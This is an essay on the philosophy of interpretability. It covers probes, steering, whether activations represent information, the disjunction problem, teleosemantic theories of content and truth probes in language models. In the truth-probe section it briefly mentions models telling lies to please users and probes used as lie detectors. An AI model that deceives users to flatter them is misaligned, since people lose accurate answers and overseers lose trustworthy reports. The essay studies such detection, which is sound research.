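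This kind of reuse can work in vision-language models. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models could judge the slant of a surface from its texture. They failed without special training, although a probe on their image encoders classified the direction of a surface's curvature correctly 96% of the time. After training on the task, they performed reasonably well. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved answers in four families of models without further training, by directing attention to the parts of the image that the models' deeper layers had already picked out as relevant.

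This argument also has some force as a point about meaning. When the company connects its new output, nothing in the old layer changes, yet a consumer-side theorist has to say that the layer's activations now represent the hour and previously didn't. It can seem odd for a state to start representing something without itself changing.

It is also hard to establish that a model never uses a piece of information. Suppose a later unit responds to the hour only in very short reviews written in the middle of the night, which make up one review in 10,000. A test on 1,000 reviews has about a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the researcher would wrongly report that the model never uses the hour. BERT's phrase boundaries are a real example of this problem, since they matter a little when the word is hidden and not at all when it is visible. Looking at weights can help, because if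 every connection from the hour's direction to the next layer is zero, no input can make that layer use it. But a nonzero connection may lead to a unit that stays inactive on every input in the test.

The privacy researcher also has a reason to count the hour, since anyone with access to the activations could recover it. Gekhman and colleagues mention a similar concern that information a language model doesn't normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal something sensitive.

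### Availability and meaning

A consumer-side theorist can grant all of this and still deny that the layer represents the hour. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age. A forester can use them, a court might accept them as evidence, and someone may later find a new use for them, but none of this means that the tree represents its own age. The arguments establish only that the hour is available in the activation.

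The oddity about the company's new output also looks less serious because things often acquire a new status through a change elsewhere. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, even if nothing else about her changes. If a state has its content partly because of how other things use it, then a change in those things can be enough to give it that content.

Possible future use is also too weak a test for representation. A developer could train a new output on anything recoverable from a layer, including the number of commas in the review or whether its third word contains an *e*. If this were enough, most early layers would represent almost everything about their input, and we would learn very little from the claim that a layer represents something. We could also require the information to be easy to read or relevant to some task, but we would then be using the usable level that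 Baker and colleagues describe, where someone has to choose the task and the reader.

The argument from rare use doesn't really favour the informational account. If a later unit responds to the hour in some reviews, and the response helps the classifier, a consumer-side theorist will agree that the model represents the hour. The two sides would disagree only if no input could ever make the model use the hour. The argument does support caution about negative results. "We found no effect on these 1,000 reviews" is a safer report than "the model doesn't use the hour".

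A defender of the informational account could object that asking what something means *for the model* already assumes the consumer-side view. That objection is fair, and no experiment in this section could settle it. But if "represent" covers both information a probe can decode and information the model uses, it applies equally to the networks that couldn't gain from tense, the random Pythia models and the model that judges depth, although only the last has a computation that the information helps. Calling what a probe finds "decodable" still lets the privacy researcher and the company's engineers say what they need to, and it avoids suggesting an effect on the model's decisions that nobody has shown.

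### When the probe becomes a consumer

The probes discussed so far read information from the model but are not part of the system. Some experiments connect the probe to the system, which adds a new consumer of that information.

Gekhman and colleagues did this by having a model produce 1,000 answers to each question and letting the probe pick the best one. Average accuracy rose from 21.2%, when the model always chose the likeliest next token, to 23.7%. When they also added the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. The model's weights were the same throughout, but the probe now acted on the information.

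Papineau's schema seems to apply to the enlarged system. The state *R* is the activation, the response *B* is choosing that answer, and the response leads to success if the answer is correct. But Papineau then claims that the producer has the function of producing *R* when that condition holds. The model's training ended before the probe existed, so nothing selected the model's activations for their effect on the probe.

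A probe reading an activation is more like an eavesdropper than the intended receiver of a signal. Some bats hunt frogs by listening for their mating calls, but selection favoured calling because it attracts mates, and we wouldn't say that the call means "food here". In the same way, the activation can be useful to the probe without being a message to it. This would change if developers went on to train the model on the probe's outputs. The model and the probe would then have a common history as producer and consumer, and the activations might come to mean whatever earned a good score from the probe.

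Much of what the probe's output means depends on the labels used to train it. Suppose the review company is in London and trains its hour probe on timestamps from its own server. The wording of a review ("just had breakfast and already furious") is more likely to reflect the local time where the customer lives. As long as nearly all the customers are in Britain, nobody will notice the difference. When the company expands to Australia, the probe's predictions for reviews written there will be about ten hours off. The label "London time" came from the researchers, and nothing in the activation distinguished London time from local time.

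One way to find out how much the label owes to the model is to see whether the model's own later layers respond to the direction that the probe found. Zou and Marttinen did something like this when they wrote the probe's reading back into the model. For objects A and B, with average activations *c*_A and *c*_B, the readout is

*z* = *v*·(*c*_A − *c*_B),

where *v* is the probe's direction for depth. A positive *z* means that the probe takes A to be closer. They then added a fixed multiple of *v* to A's activations and subtracted it from B's, or the reverse if *z* was negative, and let the remaining layers run as usual. At no point did they tell the system the right answer for the scene.

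Steering Qwen3-VL-8B along the probe's depth direction raised accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% on scenes where the nearer object sat higher. A random direction had almost no effect (41.5%), and reversing the sign pushed answers the other way. Nobody had trained the later layers to respond to the probe's direction, so their response suggests that they already used it to judge which object was closer, but too weakly. The depth label therefore describes something about the model as well as the probe.

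The evidence is much weaker for Gemma-4-12B. The same procedure raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6% on the rendered scenes and lowered it slightly, from 39.6% to 38.2%, on comparable photographs, although the probe could still read depth well. Two models can therefore support equally good depth probes while differing in how much their later layers use the direction. For Gemma, it is safer to say that depth can be read with a probe than that the model represents it there. A different direction or layer might still give a better result.

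The same question arises for tools that describe activations in words, and it is harder to answer because one sentence can mix several kinds of content. Suppose the company trains a language model to read the review classifier's activations, and for one review the model writes, "An angry customer, typing late at night, probably tired." The classifier uses evidence of the anger. The activation also contains the lateness, but the classifier doesn't use it. The tiredness may not be in the activation at all, since the language model could have guessed it from the late hour. All three parts might be true of the customer, and the wording doesn't show which one the classifier uses, which one it doesn't, and which one the language model may have guessed.

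In the labelling method that Heap and colleagues tested, the describer works from marked passages of text and its prior knowledge of language. When it writes a good label for a feature in a random network, the network has provided only a way of sorting tokens, and the description comes from the describer's prior knowledge. Running any such tool on a randomly initialised copy of the model is therefore a useful check. If the descriptions are just as accurate for the copy, their accuracy is not evidence of anything the model learned.

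What the describer reports also depends on how developers train it. If they reward it for true statements about the review, training will encourage it to report the hour. They could instead reward it for statements that help predict what the classifier's later layers will do. It would then get no reward for reporting the hour, and it would get more for saying "this will probably count as a complaint" than for listing true details about the customer's evening.

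## What makes an activation a mistake?

Some vision-language models answer depth questions wrongly even though their activations contain accurate information about depth. Other failures seem to start earlier, with an activation that occurs when it shouldn't. Suppose an image model has a feature that fires for horses but also fires for a picture of a cow at night. It's natural to say that the model has mistaken the cow for a horse, but this is hard to say on a purely correlational theory of content.

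Imagine the model processes 10,000 pictures, and the feature fires for all 1,000 horses, for 50 cows at night and for nothing else. "Horse" fits 95% of the firings, while "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. If a feature means whatever its activity correlates with best, this one means "horse or cow at night", and firing for the cows was not a mistake. Any error can be removed in the same way, by adding the case to the label with an "or", so philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

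*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies the problem to interpretability. Steve, who presents the philosophy, gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for a picture of someone impersonating her. John then imagines a network with a feature that represents only horses but sometimes fires by mistake. Researchers looking for a feature that fires if and only if there is a horse may wrongly conclude that this one is *polysemantic*, meaning that it stands for several unrelated things.

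Automatic labelling can go wrong in the same way. The label "horse or cow at night" would score higher than "horse" in a detection test, so a pipeline that keeps the best-scoring label will include a network's mistakes in the meanings of its features.

One commenter on the dialogue blames the choice of labels instead, since "looks like a horse" would fit every case without an "or". But the cow does look like a horse, so the feature's activation would still be correct. Any mistake would have to come later, when the network uses that resemblance as evidence of a horse.

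### Dretske and Fodor on error

Dretske's first answer, in his 1981 book, was to separate the period in which a system learns a concept from the period after it. While a child is learning "horse", a teacher makes sure that the relevant state occurs only in response to horses, so the state carries the information that a horse is present. After the lessons, the state keeps that content even when a cow seen at night triggers it.

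The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a cow at night would have triggered the state during the lessons too, if the teacher had shown the child one. So even during the lessons, the state carried only the information "horse or cow at night". Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that a state can acquire the function of indicating something only if the system already has the machinery to give it that function. This is a problem for explaining how representation first arises, but less of a problem for telling mistakes from correct uses.

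A neural network's learning period has a clear end, unlike a child's. The review classifier's training data presumably included delighted customers who used repeated exclamation marks. If so, the unit's firing during training didn't make a complaint certain, which Dretske requires for it to mean "complaint". The unit instead means "exclamation marks", and its 40 firings for delighted customers are not mistakes. If only angry customers in the training data had used repeated exclamation marks, and this was no accident, the unit would mean "complaint" and all 40 firings would be mistakes. Two classifiers with identical weights could therefore make different numbers of mistakes on the same reviews.

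Fodor proposed his own answer in 1987, called *asymmetric dependence*, which doesn't require a learning period. Horses make the horse feature fire, and so do cows at night, but the cows do so only because horses do. If the network stopped responding to horses, it would also stop responding to cows that look like horses, whereas it could learn to tell cows from horses and still respond to horses. On this account, the feature means "horse" because its other causes depend on that one.

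Critics reply that horses make the feature fire only because certain patterns of pixels do. If horses came to look different, the old patterns would still make it fire, so by the same reasoning the feature should mean "horse-like pattern". The cow at night also fits that meaning, so firing for it would not be a mistake. Fodor responds that a person's ability to recognise horses doesn't depend on any single appearance, since people can recognise a horse from a whinny or a hoofprint and can learn new signs. This may help with a model that processes pictures, sound and text, but it doesn't help much with a classifier with one narrow kind of input.

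In the review classifier, complaints make the unit fire only because angry customers use repeated exclamation marks. If those customers stopped using them, their complaints would no longer make the unit fire, but repeated exclamation marks still would. Under Fodor's test, the unit's label is therefore "exclamation marks", and none of the 40 is a mistake.

It is also unclear how to apply the test to a network. Many different changes to the weights would stop horses from making the feature fire, and some would leave its response to cows at night intact. Researchers could make such a change by retraining the network, but the result might depend on how they retrained it.

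### Success and bad predictions

The dialogue's answer relies on the biologist's sense of function, in which a heart that stops is still supposed to pump blood. John suggests that if training optimised a feature to fire exactly when horses are present, it represents horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect. Interpretability researchers would then have to study what training selected for as well as what the trained network does. John isn't sure this is the right approach, but he points out that it at least allows for error.

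A commenter objects that there may have been no cows at night in the past, in which case nothing selected against firing for them. The feature's responses to this cow and to any new horse are both side effects of earlier successes, so the commenter sees no reason to call it a faulty horse detector rather than a working detector of horses and cows at night. The commenter suggests instead that the firing is a malfunction if selection is going to act against it in the future.

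Oddly, whether a feature's activation is a mistake today would then depend on whether developers retrain the network next year, and no activation would be a mistake in a network that nobody trained again.

Consumer-side theorists have a better reply. Papineau asks under what condition the consumer's response to a state leads to success. Suppose later layers respond to the feature by filling in a mane. When this gave the right picture in training, it did so because there was a horse. Cows at night contributed to none of those successes, so "cow at night" isn't part of the content, whether or not training ever penalised the feature for firing on one. In the same way, the exclamation-mark unit means "complaint", and each of its 40 firings for delighted customers is a mistake, like the false signals in the mating game.

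Another commenter thinks we can explain mistakes without functions. On this view, the concepts "horse" and "horse or cow at night" differ only in the predictions they lead an observer to make. If the horse feature fires and the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, the observer is wrong if the torch reveals a cow. But an observer who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely has made no mistake, and the state may mean "horse or cow at night". The commenter also wants perceptions to count as wrong even when they concern something that had no bearing on our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

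On this view, the answer for the 40 reviews is a matter of degree and depends on how confidently later layers predict a complaint. When the unit fires, the review is a complaint 80% of the time. If later layers predict a complaint with 80% probability, that is the best prediction available from this unit, and one delighted customer doesn't show that it was wrong. If they predict a complaint with 99% probability, they are overconfident, and the fault lies in how they use the unit rather than in its firing. We can measure the difference with a common training penalty, −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. On the 200 reviews that make the unit fire, the average penalty is 0.72 bits for predicting 80% and 1.34 bits for predicting 99%.

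The commenter's proposal fits how engineers already measure error, and it needs no facts about history. However, it assumes that the predictions already have content. The classifier's output is a prediction about complaints only because its developers trained and labelled it that way, so we still need to explain what makes the output a prediction about one thing rather than another.

### A wrong state or a wrong use of it

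Whether a network has a wrong state or has misused a correct one depends on what the state means. Three invented reviews illustrate this. In the second, the earlier layers misidentify a row of the letter *l* as exclamation marks. In the third, another part of the network wrongly cancels the unit's effect.

| Review | What happens | If the unit means "exclamation marks" | If it means "complaint" |
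| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I love it!!!" | The unit fires and the complaint score rises | Right state, wrongly used | Wrong state |
| "Lllovely" | The unit fires and the complaint score rises | Wrong state | Wrong state |
| "Broken again!!!" | The unit fires but the complaint score falls | Right state, wrongly used | Right state, wrongly used |

The two labels differ only on the first review. Silencing the unit would improve the verdict on that review whichever label is correct, so an intervention like Harding's, which corrects a state and checks whether the output improves, can't show which label is correct.

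A feature can also fire in the "wrong" cases without this being a mistake. One commenter on the dialogue points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each feature responded to an odd mixture of things, as long as later layers combined enough features in the right way. For example, feature A might fire for horses and cows at night, and feature B for horses and submarines. If later layers detect a horse only when both fire, the network never confuses a cow with a horse. Training would not favour making A fire for horses alone.

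Another commenter distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a sparse autoencoder's cat element also fires for raccoons, the model may have confused the two animals, or the autoencoder may have captured the model's cat detector badly. Even if the detector itself responds to raccoons, a later part of the network may correct the error. To show that a model mistook a raccoon for a cat, a researcher would therefore need evidence that later computation treats the raccoon as a cat.

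### What is a language model supposed to do?

The consumer-side answer assumes that the network is supposed to do something. This is easy to accept for the review classifier, because its developers trained it on reviews marked as complaints or non-complaints. Language models go through several kinds of training, so a state that is a mistake by the standard of one could be correct by the standard of another.

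Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist. They note an important difference, that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower error. This difference doesn't seem to weaken the comparison if a part's function depends on why it persisted rather than how it first arose.

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Developers then often train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that this network rates highly.

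In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) shows how the two kinds of training can set different standards. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but fails to name the capital.

Pre-training can penalise a model for assigning a high probability to a correct answer. Canberra is Australia's capital, but suppose that in some collection of text, a sentence about the capital ends with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.97 bits, while one that gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% has an average penalty of 2.67 bits.

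Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the states of a model trained on text could have meaning apart from what readers give them. They think a state needs causal or informational links to things in the world and a history of selection for tracking those things. RLHF can provide that history, because raters reward answers partly for being true. Williams agrees that RLHF selects against false answers because they are false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a model can gain functions of this kind while processing examples in its prompt. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses this claim.

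*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, starts from a similar theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the features of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs rather than the world.

The case for judging a feature against people's beliefs looks good where people rate the answers. A rater who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will reward "Sydney". The condition "the answer fits the rater's beliefs" covers this reward and the rewards for true answers, while "the answer is true" misses the reward for "Sydney". But developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the result, for instance by testing whether code runs correctly, and there people's beliefs about the code don't affect the reward. One model may therefore have some features that should be judged against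 people's beliefs and others that should be judged against the facts.

### Functions from deployment

The standard could also come from what people use a model for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference proposal, calls a function set by use a *deployment function*. (An etiological function is one that comes from a thing's history.) If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its function, whatever its training rewarded.

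Under the proposal, developers' intentions can give the parts inside a model functions even though developers don't usually know what those parts do. The proposal's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because this is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. In general, a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. If it contributes by carrying information about something, it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

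The main argument for deployment functions is that they fit the goals of interpretability research. Researchers want to predict and fix failures in the tasks people now use a model for, which can differ from the tasks it was trained on. Deployment functions also help with things that appeared after training ended. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a similar worry about evolutionary theories, since people think about iPads even though iPads played no part in human evolution.

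| Source of the standard | What counts as success | Is "Warsaw" a mistake before the news spreads? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token training | Predicting what people write | No |
| RLHF, if the standard is the facts | A true answer | Yes |
| RLHF, if the standard is human belief | An answer that fits what people believe | No |
| Deployment as a source of facts | A true answer | Yes |

However, one model can have many users with different purposes. Suppose a second company uses the review classifier to find customers with strong feelings of any kind and invite them to a survey. The 40 delighted reviews that count as errors for the first company are successes for the second. Someone who accepts deployment functions must say that the unit misrepresents these reviews on the first company's computers but not on the second's.

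Deployment functions also do not settle the unit's content, even for the first company. The unit helps to find complaints by carrying information about complaints, which it does by carrying information about exclamation marks. Both contribute to the company's goal. The unit fails 40 times if its function is to carry information about complaints, but never if its function is to carry information about exclamation marks. Deployment functions are more useful for deciding whether the classifier's *verdict* is wrong than for deciding which part of the classifier made the mistake.

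### Text or world?

A model's overall task doesn't determine what each of its internal states represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) warns against inferring how a system achieves a goal from the goal itself. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving descendants, and we keep track of many truths because doing so helped our ancestors do that. Likewise, a model that only has to predict text might do it partly by keeping track of the world.

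In some cases, a model needs only text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm that assigns a vector to each word. He argues that these vectors both describe and direct, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the vector for "horse" describes how people use the word "horse". So if it is close to the vector for "unicorn" because people write about horses and unicorns in similar ways, that isn't a mistake about animals.

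Larger models are a harder case. Their activations often mirror the structure of the world. For example, the activations for colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. Williams argues that this correspondence isn't enough for representation, because correspondences are easy to find. The colours of a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. A correspondence gives a state content only if the system's processing is sensitive to the correspondence and the system succeeds because of it.

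There is some evidence for the first condition. Williams describes an experiment in which researchers found a vector that a language model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was processing "China" led to "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism, but the experiment suggests that relations between activations matter to the output.

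The second condition is difficult to test because text also mirrors the world. A model might represent which city is each country's capital, or only which names tend to occur together. Williams proposes adjusting a layer's activations to fit first one pattern and then the other more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. Australia and Nigeria are useful test cases because their most frequently mentioned cities, Sydney and Lagos, aren't their capitals. Better performance means more probable text for a model with only pre-training, and more accurate answers for a model with RLHF.

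One experiment comes close to this. Researchers pushed activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models became worse at identifying each city's country. But the experiment didn't test the rival pattern in text, and it scored the models on whether their answers were true, even though they had only learned to predict text.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) thinks that no result of this kind would be enough. A frog that snaps at pellets instead of flies goes hungry, so the world selects for states that track flies. Language models are selected for producing suitable language. When raters reward true answers, the model's connection to the world comes from them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use "outside", because going outside without a suit would kill them, but the model keeps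 recommending a walk outside for fresh air until it learns from new text.

The example shows that the model's states depend on text, and that nothing on Mars corrects them directly. It's less clear that they are *about* text. "Step outside for some fresh air" is terrible advice on Mars, but it accurately reflects how people on Earth write. If the model's states were only about text, they would contain no mistake, and the settlers would be wrong to rely on them for anything else. A settler who had learned everything from books might give the same advice, and we would say that this person had a false belief about Mars. Cojocariu can reply that the settler has experience of other things to draw on. The remaining disagreement is about whether a state needs direct contact with the world to be about it, which the Mars example doesn't settle.

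Even in people, the standard for judging some features mistaken may be text or culture. Santa Claus doesn't exist, so he can't have caused anyone's thoughts about him. One commenter on the dialogue suggests that someone who thinks Santa is green and furry is wrong because they will make bad predictions about what other people say. A Santa feature in a language model could be wrong in the same way.

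### Truth probes

Researchers have tried to find a state in language models that marks statements as true. They run true and false statements through a model and train a probe on the activations to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds, it may be detecting what the model represents as true, or something else that correlates with truth in those statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one such probe for a model with 33 billion parameters. They trained it on several topics and tested it on another, then on negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The results below are for the fourth-to-last layer, and guessing would score about 50%.

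| Probe accuracy (%) | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original statements | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 56.8 | 62.9 |

A probe could give results like these if it detected whether a statement's main words usually go together. Adding "doesn't" reverses the truth of a statement but hardly affects the association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found something that correlated with truth only in the training data. The researchers had mislabeled what the probes detected, so a wrong reading was no evidence that the model had a false belief.

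Their later paper sets four standards for calling a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly mark true statements as true, at least on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic, for example by not marking both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
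- *Use*: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

The failure on negations was a failure of coherence, and newer results suggest it depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but up to layer 10 they ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, partly because they were detecting whether a sentence contained "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models are more consistent across negations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the stricter rules of probability and finds little exact coherence.

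A bigger problem is that a model may not represent truth the same way in every context. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, it ranked a true statement above a false one only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on the longer lists did so 82% of the time, so the activations contained the information, but in a different form. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed which direction worked best. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists similar failures when researchers change the dataset or rephrase the statements.

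Models may still have a general marker of truth despite these failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truth worked on several others but missed lies that a model told to please the user. Training on all the kinds together produced a probe that worked on all of them. This is evidence of a shared direction, although a probe with such varied training could be combining several signals.

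A model can believe a false statement. A perfect truth probe would mark that statement as false, so it would not be reading the model's belief. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where the truth and the model's judgement differ. Four models answered questions about mathematics and films. Lu recorded the activation at the end of each answer and then asked the model whether the answer was correct. The models rejected some of their correct answers and endorsed some of their wrong ones.

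Lu then found the direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones on one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight tests, the direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in 57% to 87% of pairs. It therefore tended to follow the model's judgement, even though Lu had fitted it to the truth. The tests covered only confident judgements in models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

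The state along this direction is mistaken about every wrong answer the model endorses if it means "this answer is correct", but accurate about them if it means "I would endorse this answer". This result will disappoint someone building a fact-checker but may encourage someone building a lie detector, because lying is saying what you believe to be false. Lu cautions that the judgements might reflect familiarity with an answer or commitment to it, rather than an assessment of whether it is correct.

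More data of the same kind won't resolve this ambiguity. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that when truth and another label agree on every training example, the fit can't show which one a probe measures. Even success on new datasets may not be enough, because a probe could be tracking coherence or likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own probes.

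How later layers use an activation bears most directly on whether it can be mistaken at all. If they use it as a sign that a statement is true, a consumer-side theorist can say that the activation is wrong whenever the statement is false. But if they don't use it, a wrong reading is an error only by the researcher who chose the label. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore checks whether changing activations along a probe's direction has the expected effect, as well as whether the probe can classify statements as true, false or neither.

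## Which downstream effect is the meaning?

On a consumer-side theory, an activation is a mistake when later layers respond to it and the condition for their success doesn't hold. But a response has many effects, each with its own condition for success, and we can't determine what a mechanism's states mean unless something settles which function the mechanism has. PhilPapers' overview *Teleological accounts of mental content* treats this as the main objection to theories that base content on function.

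### Fly, food or dark speck?

The usual example is the frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark things moving past its eyes. Its visual state could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

Fodor made the problem harder by supposing that the flies in the frog's surroundings are exactly the small dark moving things there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, snapping at one is then just as useful as snapping at the other, so we can't use a count of past successes to choose between the labels.

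Millikan starts from the prey-catching mechanism, which uses the state. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors. It fed them because there was food where the tongue landed, whether or not that food was a fly. She concludes that the state means "food here now". Neander's reading, "small, dark, moving thing", depends instead on what the visual system responds to.

Each theory gets a definite answer by considering the function of a single mechanism. But selection favoured the whole sequence. The frog's detector responded to dark specks, which led to catches, which led to nourishment and survival. Nicholas Agar and Martinez try to account for more of this sequence. Agar includes every property that contributed to selection, so the detector means "small, dark, moving food". Martinez chooses the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, so it means something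 like "fly".

The proposals disagree about mistakes. Suppose the state occurred in response to each of these things:

| Proposed content | Dark moving pellet | Dark moving beetle (edible) | Pale grub (edible) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| "Food" (Millikan) | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| "Small, dark, moving food" (Agar) | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
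| "Fly" (Martinez) | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Some critics think Neander's answer leaves too little room for error, because it implies that a frog that fills its stomach with pellets has made no visual mistake. But her theory does allow some errors. For example, a frog with a damaged brain may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are not small dark specks.

Her best argument comes from vision science. According to mainstream theories, a visual system represents the surfaces of things before it represents anything deeper, such as whether they are edible. This is a good reason to read an early visual state as "small, dark, moving thing". It is a weaker guide to later states, closer to the movement of the tongue, and most features that interpretability researchers study lie in between.

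### Animals that avoid what they have never seen

Pietroski's kimu, imaginary creatures he described in 1992, are a harder case for consumer-side theories. Selection spread their red-detecting state only because it sends them up a hill each morning, away from the predatory snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state is about snorf. Pietroski objects that today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one if they did.

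Millikan accepts the result. The philosopher Carolyn Price goes further and argues that it explains the kimu's behaviour better. In her view, we attribute contents to make sense of behaviour, and avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red.

One could answer that enjoying the sight of red is reason enough. One could also doubt that science attributes contents to make behaviour look reasonable, since cognitive scientists want to explain what an animal can do whether or not its behaviour is reasonable. The second answer applies better to neural networks. Engineers want to know when the review classifier's exclamation-mark unit will fire and what will follow, and they don't need it to have a good reason for firing.

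"No snorf here" does explain why the kimu have the state, which "red" can't. An engineer deciding whether to remove a unit needs this kind of explanation.

### Where to stop along the chain

Defining a feature by what its consumer does with it doesn't determine which of the consumer's effects matters. Neander illustrates this with a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It increased the antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which allowed them to move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and chances of breeding. Selection favoured the new form for all of these effects.

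The classifier's unit can have a similar chain of effects. Suppose the company offers a refund to everyone whose review the classifier marks as a complaint. When the unit fires, the complaint score rises, the verdict may change, the customer may get a refund, and the company may keep a customer it would have lost.

| Effect that counts as success | Condition for success when the unit fires | Mistakes among the 200 firings |
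| --- | --- | --- |
| The complaint score rises | None, since it always rises | 0 |
| The verdict is correct | The review is a complaint | 40 |
| The company keeps a customer it would have lost | The review is a complaint, and a refund would win the customer back | 40 or more |

Papineau faced this problem with desires. A desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, then to survival. He proposed that a desire's content depends on its *specific function*, the immediate effect of a part at the lowest level of analysis where it still counts as a single part. That excludes nutrients and survival from the content.

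In the classifier, the proposal rules out the last row of the table, because keeping customers is not an immediate effect of anything in the network. It leaves unclear which of the other two rows gives the meaning. If all the later layers count as one part, their immediate effect is a verdict, and the unit means "complaint". If each later unit is a separate part, its immediate effect is just its own activation. So the unit's content depends on how finely a researcher divides the network.

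A correct verdict also requires a working computer with power, but consumer-side theorists have a good reason to leave that out of the content. They can restrict the content to conditions specific to the state, and the power is on whether or not the unit fires.

### One feature, many readers

In the simple version of the example, the frog's visual state has one consumer, but a feature in a large language model can have hundreds. Each layer adds its results to a running total of activations, called the *residual stream*, which every later layer can read. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a feature present after layer 18 is available to 14 × 32 = 448 later heads, and to 14 other blocks that process each token separately.

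Shea's 2018 theory suits such a network in that it doesn't require a clean division into producers and consumers. But to apply it, we still have to identify the outcome whose success the feature helps to explain, and different heads may contribute to different outcomes.

Even a single downstream component may respond to a feature differently in different contexts. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 language model that is active on the word "primary". They amplified it while the model continued "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

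Labelling the feature "school" because of this effect would be a mistake, even on a consumer-side theory. The vervets' eagle call makes other monkeys look up, but its content is the condition under which looking up succeeds, not "up".

The "primary" feature would presumably help the model predict "care" in a medical text and "election" in a text about American politics. Each prediction also depends on other features, so we can use the method Papineau proposed for beliefs and ask what this feature contributes to all of them. It seems to contribute the information that the word is "primary", which is also what makes the feature active. Defining a feature by its effects may therefore give the same meaning as defining it by what activates it, even when it has many different effects.

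### States that describe and direct

Other features have much simpler effects because they are close to the output. Arad and colleagues found one in layer 22 that made the model write about hair when they amplified it, although its strongest activations were never on the word "hair" or its variants. This feature might mean "the next word is *hair*", or it might be closer to an instruction to write the word.

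*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates this difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a list of groceries doesn't match what is in the bag, the fault lies with the contents of the bag when the list is a shopping list, but with the list when it is an inventory. A shopping list is *directive* because its function is to guide its user to bring about what it represents. An inventory is *descriptive* because it has to match the facts if its user is to succeed by relying on it.

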